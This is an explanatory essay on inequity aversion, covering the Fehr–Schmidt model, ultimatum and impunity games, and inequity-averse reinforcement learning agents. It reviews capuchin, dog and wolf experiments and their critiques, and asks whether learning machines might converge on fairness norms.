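# What animal inequity aversion suggests about fairness norms emerging in learning agents

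## Inequity aversion, fairness norms and convergence: what the terms mean

Inequity aversion is a measurable preference for avoiding unequal outcomes between oneself and another, or a willingness to give something up to avoid them. Economists gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1999, to explain why people in bargaining experiments turn down money. Biologists took it up with a 2003 experiment in which capuchin monkeys refused cucumber when a neighbour received a grape for the same task. Since 2018, computer scientists have written it into the rewards of learning programs. This work raises the question of whether, if monkeys, dogs and rats all object to unequal rewards, we should expect learning machines to do so too.

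Whether animals are averse to inequity is disputed. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, list positive reports for capuchins, macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins, dogs, wolves, crows and rats. They also list negative results for orangutans, squirrel monkeys, keas and cleaner fish, and for capuchins, chimpanzees and dogs in other studies. Most of the positive reports concern *disadvantageous* inequity aversion, the dislike of getting less than others, and fewer concern *advantageous* inequity aversion, the dislike of getting more.

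Even if all the positive reports of inequity aversion in animals held up, what they imply about machines would depend on whether the animals have a habit, a preference or something like a rule, and on how they acquired it.

### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999 that some people are purely selfish while others also dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, they wrote the second group's preferences as:

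U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the person's own payoff, y is the other person's, and U is utility, which the person tries to maximize. The first "max" term equals the gap in payoffs when the other person is ahead and zero otherwise, and the second does the same when the other person is behind. α (alpha) measures how much being behind lowers U, β (beta) measures how much being ahead lowers it, and both are zero for a selfish person.

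Suppose two people divide $10, and one of them has an α of 0.75 and a β of 0.25. An equal split is worth 5 to her. If she gets $8 and the other gets $2, the outcome is worth 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5, so she prefers it to equality, though less strongly than a selfish person would. If she gets $2 and the other gets $8, the outcome is worth 2 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5, so she would rather both of them got nothing. If her β were 0.6, having $8 against $2 would be worth only 4.4, and she would prefer to share equally. Her preference switches at a β of 0.5, because each dollar she hands over costs her one dollar but narrows the gap by two.

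Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α and always below 1. With a β of 1, a person would throw away a dollar just to shrink her lead by a dollar, which they thought implausible. They set no upper limit on α. They also made the preference self-centred. In a larger group, each person compares her payoff with everyone else's and averages the gaps, but does not care about inequality between two other people.

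Inequity aversion varies so much among humans that they are a rather imprecise standard for judging animals or learning agents. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467 and an average β of 0.331. But about 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or negative, and in studies that estimated both parameters, α was larger only about 40% of the time. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, report that inequality-averse people make up 7% to 12% of student samples but 23% to 68% of samples from the broader population.

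### The ultimatum, dictator and impunity games

In the **ultimatum game**, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money. The other (the responder) can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing.

People play differently. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% of the sum on average and responders reject 16% of offers. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Higher stakes did not change offers much. In an Indonesian experiment over a sum worth about three months' income to the players, 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

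The formula accounts for the rejections. If the sum is 1 and the responder's share s is less than half, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her and rejecting is worth zero. She therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 30% when α is 0.75, and it stays below one half however large α becomes.

In the **dictator game**, one player divides the money and the other receives what is left, with no veto. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) summarises an earlier meta-analysis, which found that 64% of dictators give something and that the average gift is 28.3%. Dictators cannot be rejected, so the drop from 40% in the ultimatum game to 28% here suggests that fear of rejection explains some of the generosity in the ultimatum game. The linear formula fits the dictator game less well, because it predicts that a dictator will give either nothing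 (β below one half) or exactly half (β above it), whereas many dictators give something in between.

In the **impunity game**, the responder can refuse her share, but the proposer keeps his either way, so refusing widens the gap between them. If the proposer offers the responder from the earlier example $2 out of $10, accepting is worth −2.5 to her. If she refuses, she gets nothing while he keeps $8, which is worth −0.75 × 8 = −6 to her. No value of α makes refusal the better choice.

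Some people refuse anyway, though estimates of how many vary. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) reported that 30% to 40% of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game, and attributed this to anger and a wish to preserve one's integrity. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023), Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues found much lower rates, with responders rejecting 6.5% of unfair offers in the impunity game and 33.3% in the ultimatum game. Their proposers did not know which game they were playing, so unfair offers were about equally common in both, and responders had no reason to expect worse treatment in either. Responders also reported more anger in the impunity game, where they rejected less. The 2023 study offers the cleaner comparison, and it suggests that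 most people who reject want the rejection to cost the proposer something, though it does not rule out a minority who refuse on principle or out of anger.

As Oberliessen and Kalenscher point out, many animal studies use accept/reject tasks, in which an animal can take or refuse a reward, and these tasks have the structure of the impunity game. A monkey that throws back its cucumber does not deprive its neighbour of the grape. Its refusal increases the inequality between them, so the Fehr–Schmidt formula, applied to the payoffs of that one trial, cannot explain it. The monkey might be protesting in a way that benefits it later, or it might just be frustrated.

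### Behaviour, preference and norm

"Fairness" covers three things that need different evidence.

*Fair behaviour* means only that equal outcomes occur. A record of who got what is enough to establish it, but reveals little about motive. A completely selfish proposer will offer 40% if he expects the responder to reject anything lower. People who care a lot about equality can also produce very unequal results. Fehr and Charness describe two responders who compete for a single offer, each of whom would reject anything under 40% if she were alone with the proposer. The proposer offers 3%. Both accept, because each expects the other to accept and so cannot prevent the inequality by refusing. Fehr and Schmidt discuss a French experiment of this type in which, by the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero.

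An agent has a *fairness preference* if it values equality for its own sake. The evidence is that it gives something up for equality when it can expect no later gain. Economists therefore prefer experiments in which strangers meet anonymously and only once, so that no one can build a reputation or expect a favour in return. This is hard to arrange with animals, because an experimenter cannot tell a monkey that it will never see its partner again.

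Sacrifice alone is not quite enough to show inequity aversion, since someone who gives money away in a dictator game may care about the recipient's welfare rather than equality. A sharper test is a choice in which equality would make someone poorer. In an experiment by Charness and Rabin that Fehr and Charness recount, participants chose between 400 for each player and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other player. Although the equal option would have cost them nothing, 69% chose the unequal one. Many people who look egalitarian in a dictator game would presumably do the same.

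A *fairness norm* belongs to a group. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Social Norms and Human Cooperation*, define social norms as standards of behaviour based on widely shared beliefs about how group members ought to act. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow such a rule on condition that they believe that others follow it and that others think they should follow it too. Enforcement is also part of a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a view that norms let people hold one another to account, including through praise and blame.

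Behaviour would suggest a norm if it changed when beliefs about other people's expectations changed, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Punishment by a bystander would also suggest one. In third-party punishment experiments, an onlooker watches a dictator divide money with someone else and can then spend her own money to reduce the dictator's payoff. A purely selfish onlooker would never do this, but many onlookers do when the division is unfair. An animal that protests only when it is the one with the cucumber has not shown anything comparable.

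### Conserved and convergent traits

A *conserved* trait is one that species share because they inherited it from a common ancestor, while a *convergent* trait evolved separately in different lineages. The forelimbs of birds and bats illustrate both. The bones (one in the upper arm, two in the forearm) are conserved because both animals inherited them from an early four-limbed ancestor. The wings are convergent because that ancestor could not fly, and the two groups evolved wings independently, birds with feathers and bats with stretched skin.

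Only convergence helps much in predicting how a new kind of mind will behave. If monkeys, dogs and rats dislike unequal rewards because an early mammal did, they represent a single origin, and a machine has no mammalian ancestor to inherit the trait from. If the trait arose several times from different starting points, something about the problem these animals faced probably favours it, and a machine facing the same problem might arrive at the same answer. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of independent origins, not the number of species. Copying doesn't count as convergence either, since a system that learned from human writing may reproduce human views about fairness simply because they were in the text.

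The argument also needs a candidate for the shared problem. One prominent candidate, proposed by Sarah Brosnan, a co-author of the 2003 capuchin study, is long-term cooperation between animals that are not close relatives. On this view, inequity aversion protects cooperators by helping them detect exploitation. Learning machines can also face a version of this problem.

### Reinforcement learning and social dilemmas

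A *reinforcement learner* is an agent that changes its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each step it observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward. Its *policy*, the rule that links observations to actions, is close to random early in training. In a common design, the agent also estimates how much reward lies ahead. When an action turns out better than the estimate, the learning procedure makes that action more likely in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, less likely. Over many repetitions this can produce elaborate behaviour that nobody programmed directly.

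Learning agents usually give less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 3.5 today, so an agent can easily miss a harm that builds up slowly. Learning is harder when several agents learn side by side, because each one's best action depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing their behavior.

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each individual gains by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

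| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so two selfish players who meet once end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines social dilemmas more broadly, to include larger groups and games that unfold over time. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating too), fear (defecting among defectors yields more than cooperating alone),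 or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Real cases include irrigation channels, where each farmer would rather leave the maintenance to the others, and fisheries, where each fisher gains from a catch that depletes the shared stock.

Inequity aversion can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not guarantee it. With the payoffs above, the Fehr–Schmidt formula makes defecting against a cooperator worth 5 − 5β. This is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once β exceeds 0.4, so an agent that dislikes being ahead this much will cooperate with a partner who cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so the same agent defects. Two such agents can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what each has learned to expect.

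Hughes and colleagues built agents on this principle, adding the two penalties as an *intrinsic reward*, a term that does not come from the environment. Nobody has to infer these agents' preference from their behaviour, because the programmers put it there. An agent that learns to split things equally without such a term is harder to interpret, because its fair behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has a preference for fairness. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the payoffs so that equal splits reduce the agent's own reward and bring no later benefit, then see whether it still chooses them. Even that result would need careful interpretation, since the agent may carry on for a while out of habit, and if training continues under the new payoffs, it will tend to stop sharing through the same trial and error by which it learned to.

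## Capuchins and unequal pay, 2003 to 2015

Capuchins are small South American monkeys that live in groups, share food readily and can learn to barter. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, Brosnan and de Waal (2003) used bartering to test whether a capuchin compares its pay with a neighbour's. They worked at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Atlanta, with monkeys that had practised trading tokens with a person for food for at least two years.

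### The 2003 experiment

Two monkeys from the same group sat side by side, separated by a mesh partition, so each could watch the other's exchanges. Brosnan gave a monkey a small granite rock as a token, then held out her open palm. If the monkey put the rock in her palm within 60 seconds, she gave the monkey a reward from a transparent bowl, either a grape or a quarter of a slice of cucumber. All the monkeys chose grape over cucumber at least 90% of the time, but they worked readily for cucumber when nothing better was available.

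The main study had five subjects, all adult females. The subject and her partner alternated turns, with the partner going first, until each had taken 25. Each subject went through four conditions twice each, on different days.

| Condition | What happened next door | What the subject earned | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Partner exchanged a token for cucumber | Cucumber | 5% |
| Inequality | Partner exchanged a token for a grape | Cucumber | 40% |
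| Effort control | Partner got a grape without handing over a token | Cucumber | 80% |
| Food control | No partner; a grape went into the partner's empty place | Cucumber | 45% |

The original paper shows refusals in a bar chart without printing the percentages. The percentages above follow from the rates of completed exchange (95%, 60%, 20% and 55%) that Duncan (2003) gave in *Yerkes study*, Emory University's report on the work.

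In 45% of refusals the monkey failed to hand back the token, and in the other 55% it did not accept or eat the cucumber. Often it threw the token or the food out of the chamber. This was unusual, since in two years of bartering these capuchins had failed to return a token in fewer than 5% of trials.

Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins judge a reward by comparing it with what is available and with what others get for their effort, and they saw this as support for an early evolutionary origin of inequity aversion. The statistics clearly showed that the monkeys refused more often when grapes were present, and most often when the partner got a grape without working for it. But the monkeys refused about as often when the adjacent cage was empty as when a partner got a better reward, and critics soon raised this as an objection.

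### The visible grape, the earlier grape and the missing males

The psychologist Clive Wynne argued in 2004 that the monkeys were reacting to the grape, regardless of who got it. *Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008) reports the figures Wynne used, which differ slightly from Emory's. In Wynne's figures, monkeys refused 43% of the time when a partner got the grape and 49% of the time when the grape went into an empty cage (the food control). Inequity cannot explain refusals in the food control, because no other monkey is better off. If seeing a grape is enough to make a monkey refuse cucumber, inequity may not be needed to explain refusals in the other condition either.

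Brosnan and de Waal (2004) replied in *Fair refusal by capuchin monkeys* that the averages hid a difference in the trend. Over the 25 trials, refusals rose when a partner was getting the grapes and fell when the grapes piled up in an empty cage. In the 2003 paper, this comparison was statistically weak. With five monkeys, the test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold, because chance alone would make all five change in the same direction in 2 cases out of 32, or about 6%. For the reply, they fitted a line through the refusals in each condition and found that the slopes differed significantly.

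The slopes are the best evidence in the original data that the partner mattered, but they are not conclusive. The test has 69 residual degrees of freedom, which is what three lines fitted to 25 points each would leave, so it seems to treat trials as independent even though they all came from the same five monkeys. The food control also differed from the inequality condition in two ways, because the subject had no better-rewarded neighbour and no company at all. A monkey may also get used to a heap of grapes that nobody touches, while a neighbour who eats one every minute keeps drawing attention to them.

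Oberliessen and Kalenscher report that van Wolkenten, Brosnan and de Waal offered another defence, that the grapes were equally visible in the equality and inequality conditions. If so, visibility could not explain why refusals differed. But the 2003 paper states that grapes were visible in every condition except equality, so this defence doesn't work for the original experiment.

Roma and colleagues raised a different problem in 2006. Many mammals work less, or eat less, when a reward suddenly gets worse, an effect psychologists call *successive negative contrast*. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) explains that some of the capuchins had received grapes as partners before they were tested as subjects, so cucumber was worse than what they had received before. Brosnan and de Waal reanalyzed their data and found no difference between these monkeys and the others. That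 counts against the objection, but with five animals split into two groups, the comparison could detect only a very large effect.

Brosnan and de Waal began with five female and five male capuchins and compared only equal and unequal rewards. The males showed no effect, so the researchers continued with only the females, repeating both conditions and adding the two controls. They suggested that female capuchins attend more closely to the value of goods and services, but acknowledged that the sample was too small to compare the sexes. Retesting only the animals that responded is legitimate, but the resulting refusal rates describe those five females, not capuchins in general. Later studies weaken the evidence for a sex difference. Fletcher found an effect in males, as did Talbot and colleagues in 2018, in a sample of 12 males and one female.

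### Why a refusal cannot reduce the inequality

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made a more basic objection in 2004. Refusing the cucumber only widens the gap in rewards, so a monkey that disliked inequality should have eaten it.

Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a monkey should accept the cucumber even if she dislikes having less than her neighbour. Suppose cucumber is worth 1 to her and a grape is worth 3, and let α measure how much she dislikes being behind. If she accepts, she has 1 and her neighbour has 3, which is worth 1 − 2α to her. If she refuses, she has nothing and her neighbour still has 3, which is worth −3α. Accepting is better by 1 + α, which is positive and increases with α. With an α of 0.75, for example, accepting is worth −0.5 and refusing −2.25.

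Including the effort of the work does not explain the refusals. If she spends effort worth e handing back the token, the advantage of accepting becomes (1 − e)(1 + α). This is positive as long as e is below 1, and e must be below 1 because the same monkey did the same work for cucumber in the equality condition. The result is the same when the partner gets the grape for free.

In an ultimatum game with the same payoffs, a rejection would be worth 0 to the responder, so she should reject when 1 − 2α is negative, which means α is above 0.5. That threshold is close to the human average Nunnari and Pozzi found, so many people would reject such an offer and many would accept it. The capuchin is playing an impunity game, so she can't take away her partner's payoff by refusing her own.

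Refusing the cucumber makes sense within that trial only if the cucumber has negative value to the capuchin. Frustration might make its value negative, but then frustration would explain the refusal.

In their reply, Brosnan and de Waal largely accepted this. They wrote that the monkeys could not change the division and so could not actively avoid inequality. Their aim had been to find evolutionary precursors of inequity aversion, and they listed three: noticing that rewards and efforts differ between individuals, reacting when another individual gets a better reward for the same task, and making a sacrifice to change what the other gets. They placed their experiment mainly at the second step. This is a considerably weaker claim than that monkeys prefer equality, because the definition of inequity aversion they had borrowed from Fehr and Schmidt requires the third step.

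### Protest, commitment and signals to a partner

A refusal that makes no sense on one trial could still benefit the monkey later. Brosnan and de Waal (2014) argued that cooperation between non-relatives depends on each party gaining in proportion to its effort. Refusing could protect a monkey's share in several ways.

The refusal could be a *protest* to the experimenter, meant to bring a better offer next time. Refusing never brought a better offer in the 2003 experiment, so a monkey that learned from the consequences should have refused less over time. Instead, refusals tended to rise when a partner was getting grapes. This is some evidence against a calculated protest, though 25 trials may be too few to undo years of experience with people who do respond to complaints. A monkey could also protest without a partner present, to a person who puts grapes in an empty cage, so this account leaves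 open whether she objects to getting less than her neighbour or to getting cucumber from someone who has grapes. Researchers later tried to separate these possibilities in chimpanzees by having a machine hand out the food.

A second possibility is *commitment*. A monkey known for refusing bad deals may get better ones. If the tendency to refuse is emotional, it may persist even when refusing is useless. This would explain refusals in an impunity game, but the tendency only improves a monkey's deals if others notice it and have some control over the division. The partner in the 2003 experiment could see the refusals but did not set either monkey's reward.

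The refusal might also be a signal to the partner, to get it to share or to warn it that cooperation is about to end. This is plausible because capuchins do share food and only a mesh separated the pair. If refusal is a signal, a partner's presence should make it more common. Fontenot, Watson and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Food Preferences on Token Exchange and Behavioural Responses to Inequality*, found that a partner's presence had no effect on whether capuchins accepted or ate the worse food. National Geographic's *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals* suggests another explanation, that outside the laboratory a cheated monkey might leave and find another partner. A monkey in a test chamber can't leave, so refusing could be the closest available substitute.

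Brosnan, Freeman and de Waal (2006) came closer to testing these ideas, because their experiment gave each monkey some power over the other. Two capuchins had to pull a bar at the same time to bring food within reach, and sometimes one portion was better than the other. If either monkey stopped pulling, neither got food, as when a player rejects an offer in the ultimatum game. *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, a review by Schweinfurth and Call (2021), reports that the capuchins succeeded about as well with unequal rewards as with equal ones, but that pairs that took turns getting the better food did better than pairs that did not.

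That pattern fits the idea that monkeys withhold work from a partner who always takes the best portion. A selfish monkey that expects to meet the same partner again also gains by holding out for its turn, so the pattern does not require a dislike of inequality. The experimenters also did not assign pairs to take turns, so pairs that got on well may have been better at both sharing and pulling.

*Capuchin monkeys punish those who have more* (Marginal Revolution, 2016) reproduces the abstract of an experiment that gives more direct evidence that capuchins will act against a better-off partner. Monkeys consistently punished a partner that had gained some food, whether or not the partner had caused the unequal distribution on purpose. They did so only when the punishment directly left the partner worse off, and a non-social comparison suggested that frustration was not the cause. The Fehr–Schmidt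 formula can explain this behaviour, because reducing the partner's payoff narrows the gap, but the researchers acknowledged that spite can explain it too. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether capuchins also punish a partner that has no more than they do.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other laboratories began with a simpler version of the test, in which the monkeys got food without having to do a task. Roma and colleagues (2006) tested eight females in pairs. One monkey, the witness, always received cucumber, while the other, the model, received either grapes or cucumber. The witnesses refused cucumber equally often whichever food the model received. But when models that were used to grapes got cucumber, they refused more of it than the witnesses did. This suggests that the food a monkey received earlier affects its refusals more than what its neighbour is getting.

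In *Are capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) inequity averse?*, Dubreuil, Gentile and Visalberghi (2006) tested six capuchins in Rome, separating the sight of the better food from its delivery to a partner. The monkeys refused the less preferred food when they could see the better one but did not get it. When a partner received the better food and ate it, the monkeys behaved as they did in the control condition. Dubreuil and colleagues concluded that refusals came from frustration, and that watching a companion eat makes a monkey more willing to eat too. If so, a partner has two opposite effects, and the 2003 food control, in which the monkey was alone, may have overstated how often a monkey in company would refuse at the mere sight of a grape. That would make the original comparison somewhat biased against Brosnan and de Waal's inequity explanation.

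Dindo and de Waal also found that 12 female capuchins at Yerkes did not respond to inequity when they were given food without having to work for it. The original finding came from the same centre, so this result is hard to attribute to hostile researchers or unusual monkeys. Unequal rewards might still bother capuchins, but only when they have worked for them.

In 2007, van Wolkenten, Brosnan and de Waal tested this directly with 13 monkeys, nine of them female, and varied how much work an exchange required. Unequal rewards again made the monkeys less willing to exchange, and they did worst when they had to work hard while a partner got the better reward. In some trials, the monkeys saw the better food beforehand but both received the worse one, and Fletcher thinks the experiment ruled out Roma's frustration account. It is the strongest positive token-exchange study in this period, with more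 than twice as many subjects as the 2003 experiment and a better control for seeing the grape, although the same group ran both.

Two other laboratories that used tokens got negative results. Fontenot and colleagues tested five females and found no sign that capuchins assessed a partner's effort or its better food. Silberberg and colleagues (2009) found no inequity aversion in females in Rome. Schweinfurth and Call list 11 animals for the Rome study, while the later dataset in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, by Ritov, Völter and colleagues, has seven.

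#### Letting the monkey choose the division

Fletcher responded to Henrich's objection by giving the monkeys control over the outcome. Her capuchins, all male, chose between two drawers. The chooser got one piece of food from either drawer, but a partner on the other side got one piece from one drawer and three from the other. Seven monkeys were choosers, each with seven different partners, and each made 84 choices with a partner present and 84 without one.

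The monkeys picked the equal drawer more often than chance when a partner was present (p = 0.022) and chose at random when there was no partner. The difference between the two conditions was also significant (p = 0.038). Six of the seven monkeys favoured the equal drawer when a partner was present, but the preference was statistically significant in only one of them.

This design avoids many of the problems with the earlier ones. The chooser always gets the same food, so it has no better reward of its own to be frustrated about, and its choice changes the inequality. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the equal drawer is worth 1 and the unequal one 1 − 2α, so a monkey with any α above zero, however small, should choose equality. But the chooser gives up no food by doing so, so the experiment cannot show that a capuchin would sacrifice anything for equality. A monkey that wanted its partner to have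 as little as possible would also make the same choices.

Takimoto, Kuroshima and Fujita (2010) used similar drawers to test whether six capuchins in Kyoto disliked getting more than a partner. The monkeys preferred an equal outcome to one that favoured themselves, but only when the partner was subordinate and not hidden by a screen. When no equal option was available, they preferred to give a subordinate partner more than they got themselves. This looks like generosity to subordinates rather than a preference for equality, and it is hard to reconcile with Fletcher's finding that monkeys avoided giving their partners extra. In a 2011 follow-up, Takimoto and Fujita found the preference for equality only when both monkeys had helped to obtain the food.

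Two studies from Yale found no inequity aversion in capuchins. Sheskin and colleagues (2014) tested four monkeys in a task where avoiding inequality required no sacrifice. McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), who shared Henrich's worry about refusals that widen the gap, built an apparatus on which monkeys pressed one of two buttons to accept or reject an unequal division, and had to make a sacrifice to avoid it. The monkeys showed no inequity aversion, whether they would get less than their partner or more. Ritov and colleagues include six monkeys from this study, and Schweinfurth and Call count eight. Because the task required a sacrifice, it came closer than Fletcher's to the economists' definition, and its negative result weakens the case that capuchins have a fairness preference, although the study had too few animals to rule out a modest one.

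### What might explain the split

| Study | Laboratory | Monkeys | Task | Inequity response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosnan and de Waal, 2003 | Yerkes | 5 | Token exchange | Yes |
| Roma et al., 2006 | US National Institutes of Health | 8 | Free food | No |
| Dubreuil and colleagues, 2006 | Rome | 6 | Free food | No |
| Dindo and de Waal, 2007 | Yerkes | 12 | Free food | No |
| van Wolkenten et al., 2007 | Yerkes | 13 | Token exchange | Yes |
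| Fontenot and colleagues, 2007 | New Iberia | 5 | Token exchange, free food | No |
| Fletcher, 2008 | Georgia | 7 | Choice of drawers | Yes |
| Silberberg et al., 2009 | Rome | 7 or 11 | Token exchange | No |
| Takimoto et al., 2010 | Kyoto | 6 | Choice of drawers | Yes, towards subordinates |
| Sheskin et al., 2014 | Yale | 4 | Token exchange | No |
| McAuliffe et al., 2015 | Yale | 6 or 8 | Choice by button | No |

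The clearest pattern is that capuchins respond to inequity more often when they work for food. In Schweinfurth and Call's review of 17 capuchin studies, none of the five datasets with free food showed an inequity response, compared with about half of those with token exchange and four out of five in which monkeys pulled a bar or drawer. Amici (2012) suggests this is because free food resembles ordinary feeding, where some animals always get more than others. Work may lead monkeys to compare their effort with their reward.

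Schweinfurth and Call take the free-food results as evidence against frustration, since a monkey that receives free cucumber can still see a grape it isn't getting. This does not quite follow, because we would expect effort to matter under either explanation. If seeing a grape makes cucumber slightly less attractive, a monkey may still eat cucumber that is already in front of it but decide that cucumber it has to work for is no longer worth the trouble.

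Effort also cannot explain why token exchange produced positive results at Yerkes and negative ones in Rome and New Iberia. De Waal's suggestion that monkeys respond more to inequity side by side than face to face fits only some of the results. Fontenot's monkeys faced each other and did not respond, as he would predict. But Silberberg's sat side by side and did not respond either, while Fletcher's and Takimoto's responded even though they faced each other.

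Feeding routines fit the results better. Schweinfurth and Call asked the researchers how they kept their animals and found that colonies with plenty of food available around the time of testing tended to show inequity aversion, while colonies on fixed mealtimes did not. Perhaps monkeys reject cucumber only when they are well fed. The idea is plausible, but it rests on replies about six colonies. Schweinfurth and Call examined seven possible factors, so one or two could easily have matched the results by chance, and nobody had tested this one by varying the monkeys' hunger. Well-fed monkeys would also be more willing to refuse food out of disappointment, so even a confirmed effect would not show that they care what their neighbour receives.

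Small samples may explain much of the disagreement. The median capuchin study had eight animals, and individuals differ widely in how they respond, so one or two unusual monkeys can determine a study's result. Schweinfurth and Call consider false positives an unlikely explanation because several laboratories reported positive results. That is only partly reassuring, since any laboratory can publish an effect more easily than a null result. In 2024, Ritov and colleagues pooled the raw data from 43 capuchins in five accept/reject studies. The monkeys refused somewhat more often when a partner was better treated, but the difference was not statistically significant.

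## Dogs, wolves and rats, 2009 to 2024

Dogs were the first non-primates in which researchers reported a response to unequal rewards. By 2018 more than 140 dogs had taken part in such experiments, according to *Inequity aversion in dogs*, so the results depend less on one or two unusual animals than the capuchin results do. They are still hard to interpret because most of the positive findings rely on a control condition that may have misled the dogs. In experiments with rats, researchers instead let the animal choose how much its partner gets.

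### The paw task

Friederike Range and three colleagues published the original dog experiment in 2009. Two dogs from the same household, a subject and a partner, sat side by side in front of an experimenter who had a bowl of bread and sausage. The experimenter asked each dog in turn for its paw, starting with the partner. According to Scientific American's *Proto-Fairness?*, 29 dogs took part, and each session lasted up to 30 rounds. If the subject did not respond, the experimenter repeated the command up to ten times and then ended the session. The owners reported that their dogs preferred sausage to bread.

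| Condition | Partner | Subject | What the subject did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Bread for a paw | Bread for a paw | Baseline |
| Quality inequity | Sausage for a paw | Bread for a paw | Kept going as in the equity condition |
| Effort control | Bread for nothing | Bread for a paw | Kept going as in the equity condition |
| Reward inequity | Bread for a paw | Nothing for a paw | Stopped sooner |
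| No reward | No partner | Nothing for a paw | Kept going longer than beside a rewarded partner |

In the reward-inequity condition, the test dogs gave their paw in about two-thirds of the 30 rounds, according to National Geographic's *Dogs frown on unfair rewards*. They also needed more commands than in the equity or no-reward conditions. They yawned, scratched, licked their lips and looked away from their partner more often, which the researchers counted as signs of stress.

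Unlike the capuchins, the dogs did not seem to mind if a partner got better food or got its food without working, and they never refused anything they were offered. Range and colleagues suggested that dogs may be unable to compare their own ratio of effort to reward with another dog's, and they called the response a primitive form of inequity aversion. Scientific American suggests that trained dogs may instead be so eager to obey people that they will work for bread whatever the dog beside them gets.

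A dog that stops giving its paw in the reward-inequity condition loses no food, because it was getting none. Suppose a piece of bread is worth 1 and the effort of lifting a paw lowers the dog's payoff by a small amount e. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, giving a paw is worth −e − α(1 + e) to a dog whose partner has just eaten, and refusing is worth −α. Refusing is better by e(1 + α), so even a selfish dog (α = 0) should stop once it has learned that no bread is coming. An inequity-averse dog has a slightly stronger reason to stop, because working for nothing puts it further behind its partner.

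The evidence for inequity aversion is that dogs stop sooner beside a rewarded partner than in the control conditions, not that they stop at all. The choice of controls is therefore crucial.

### Repeats with dogs and wolves

*Inequity Aversion Negatively Affects Tolerance and Contact-Seeking Behaviours towards Partner and Experimenter* (Brucks, Essler and colleagues, 2016) repeated the paw task with 32 dogs that were new to it and found the same pattern. These dogs stopped giving their paw earlier than Range's did, perhaps because the partner now got sausage while the subject got nothing.

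The researchers also watched what the dogs did afterwards. After reward inequity, subjects spent less time near their partner and took longer to approach the experimenter. They shared food with the partner for a shorter time after both reward inequity and quality inequity. Hunger might explain why a dog that has earned nothing shares less, but it explains less well why a dog that has been eating its usual reward does so. Dogs may therefore notice that a partner is getting better food even though they keep working.

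Domestication may explain the response. McAuliffe (2021) points out in *A comparative test of inequity aversion in domestic dogs and dingoes* that dogs get almost all their food from people, often in return for work. Dogs that kept track of how people handed out food may have done better over the generations. If the response comes from domestication, wolves should not have it.

Essler, Marshall-Pescini and Range tested this in 2017 with captive wolves and similarly raised dogs that lived in packs. The animals pressed a buzzer on command instead of giving a paw. Both species pressed it fewer times when only the partner got food than when both animals did, or when they worked alone for no reward. Three of nine wolves and two of nine dogs also stopped when both animals got food but the partner's was better. All five had pressed it the full 30 times when the rewards were equal, so they were giving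 up food they would otherwise have worked for, as the capuchins did.

This is good evidence that domestication did not create the response. Contact with people could still have played a part, since these wolves had also learned to work for food from people. Living with people may even weaken the response. A university press release carried by the German science news service idw (2017) reports that after unequal treatment the wolves kept away from humans, while the dogs did not. Essler, in *Fair or unfair?*, adds that the dogs, unlike the wolves, went back to work when called.

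*What Are the Ingredients for an Inequity Paradigm?* (Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2017) tested whether dogs react to the partner's food or to the person who hands it out. The researchers trained 44 pet dogs to press a buzzer. For 20 of them, a visible experimenter gave the command and pushed a bowl of food into the enclosure. For the other 24, someone hidden behind a curtain moved the buzzer and bowls with sticks.

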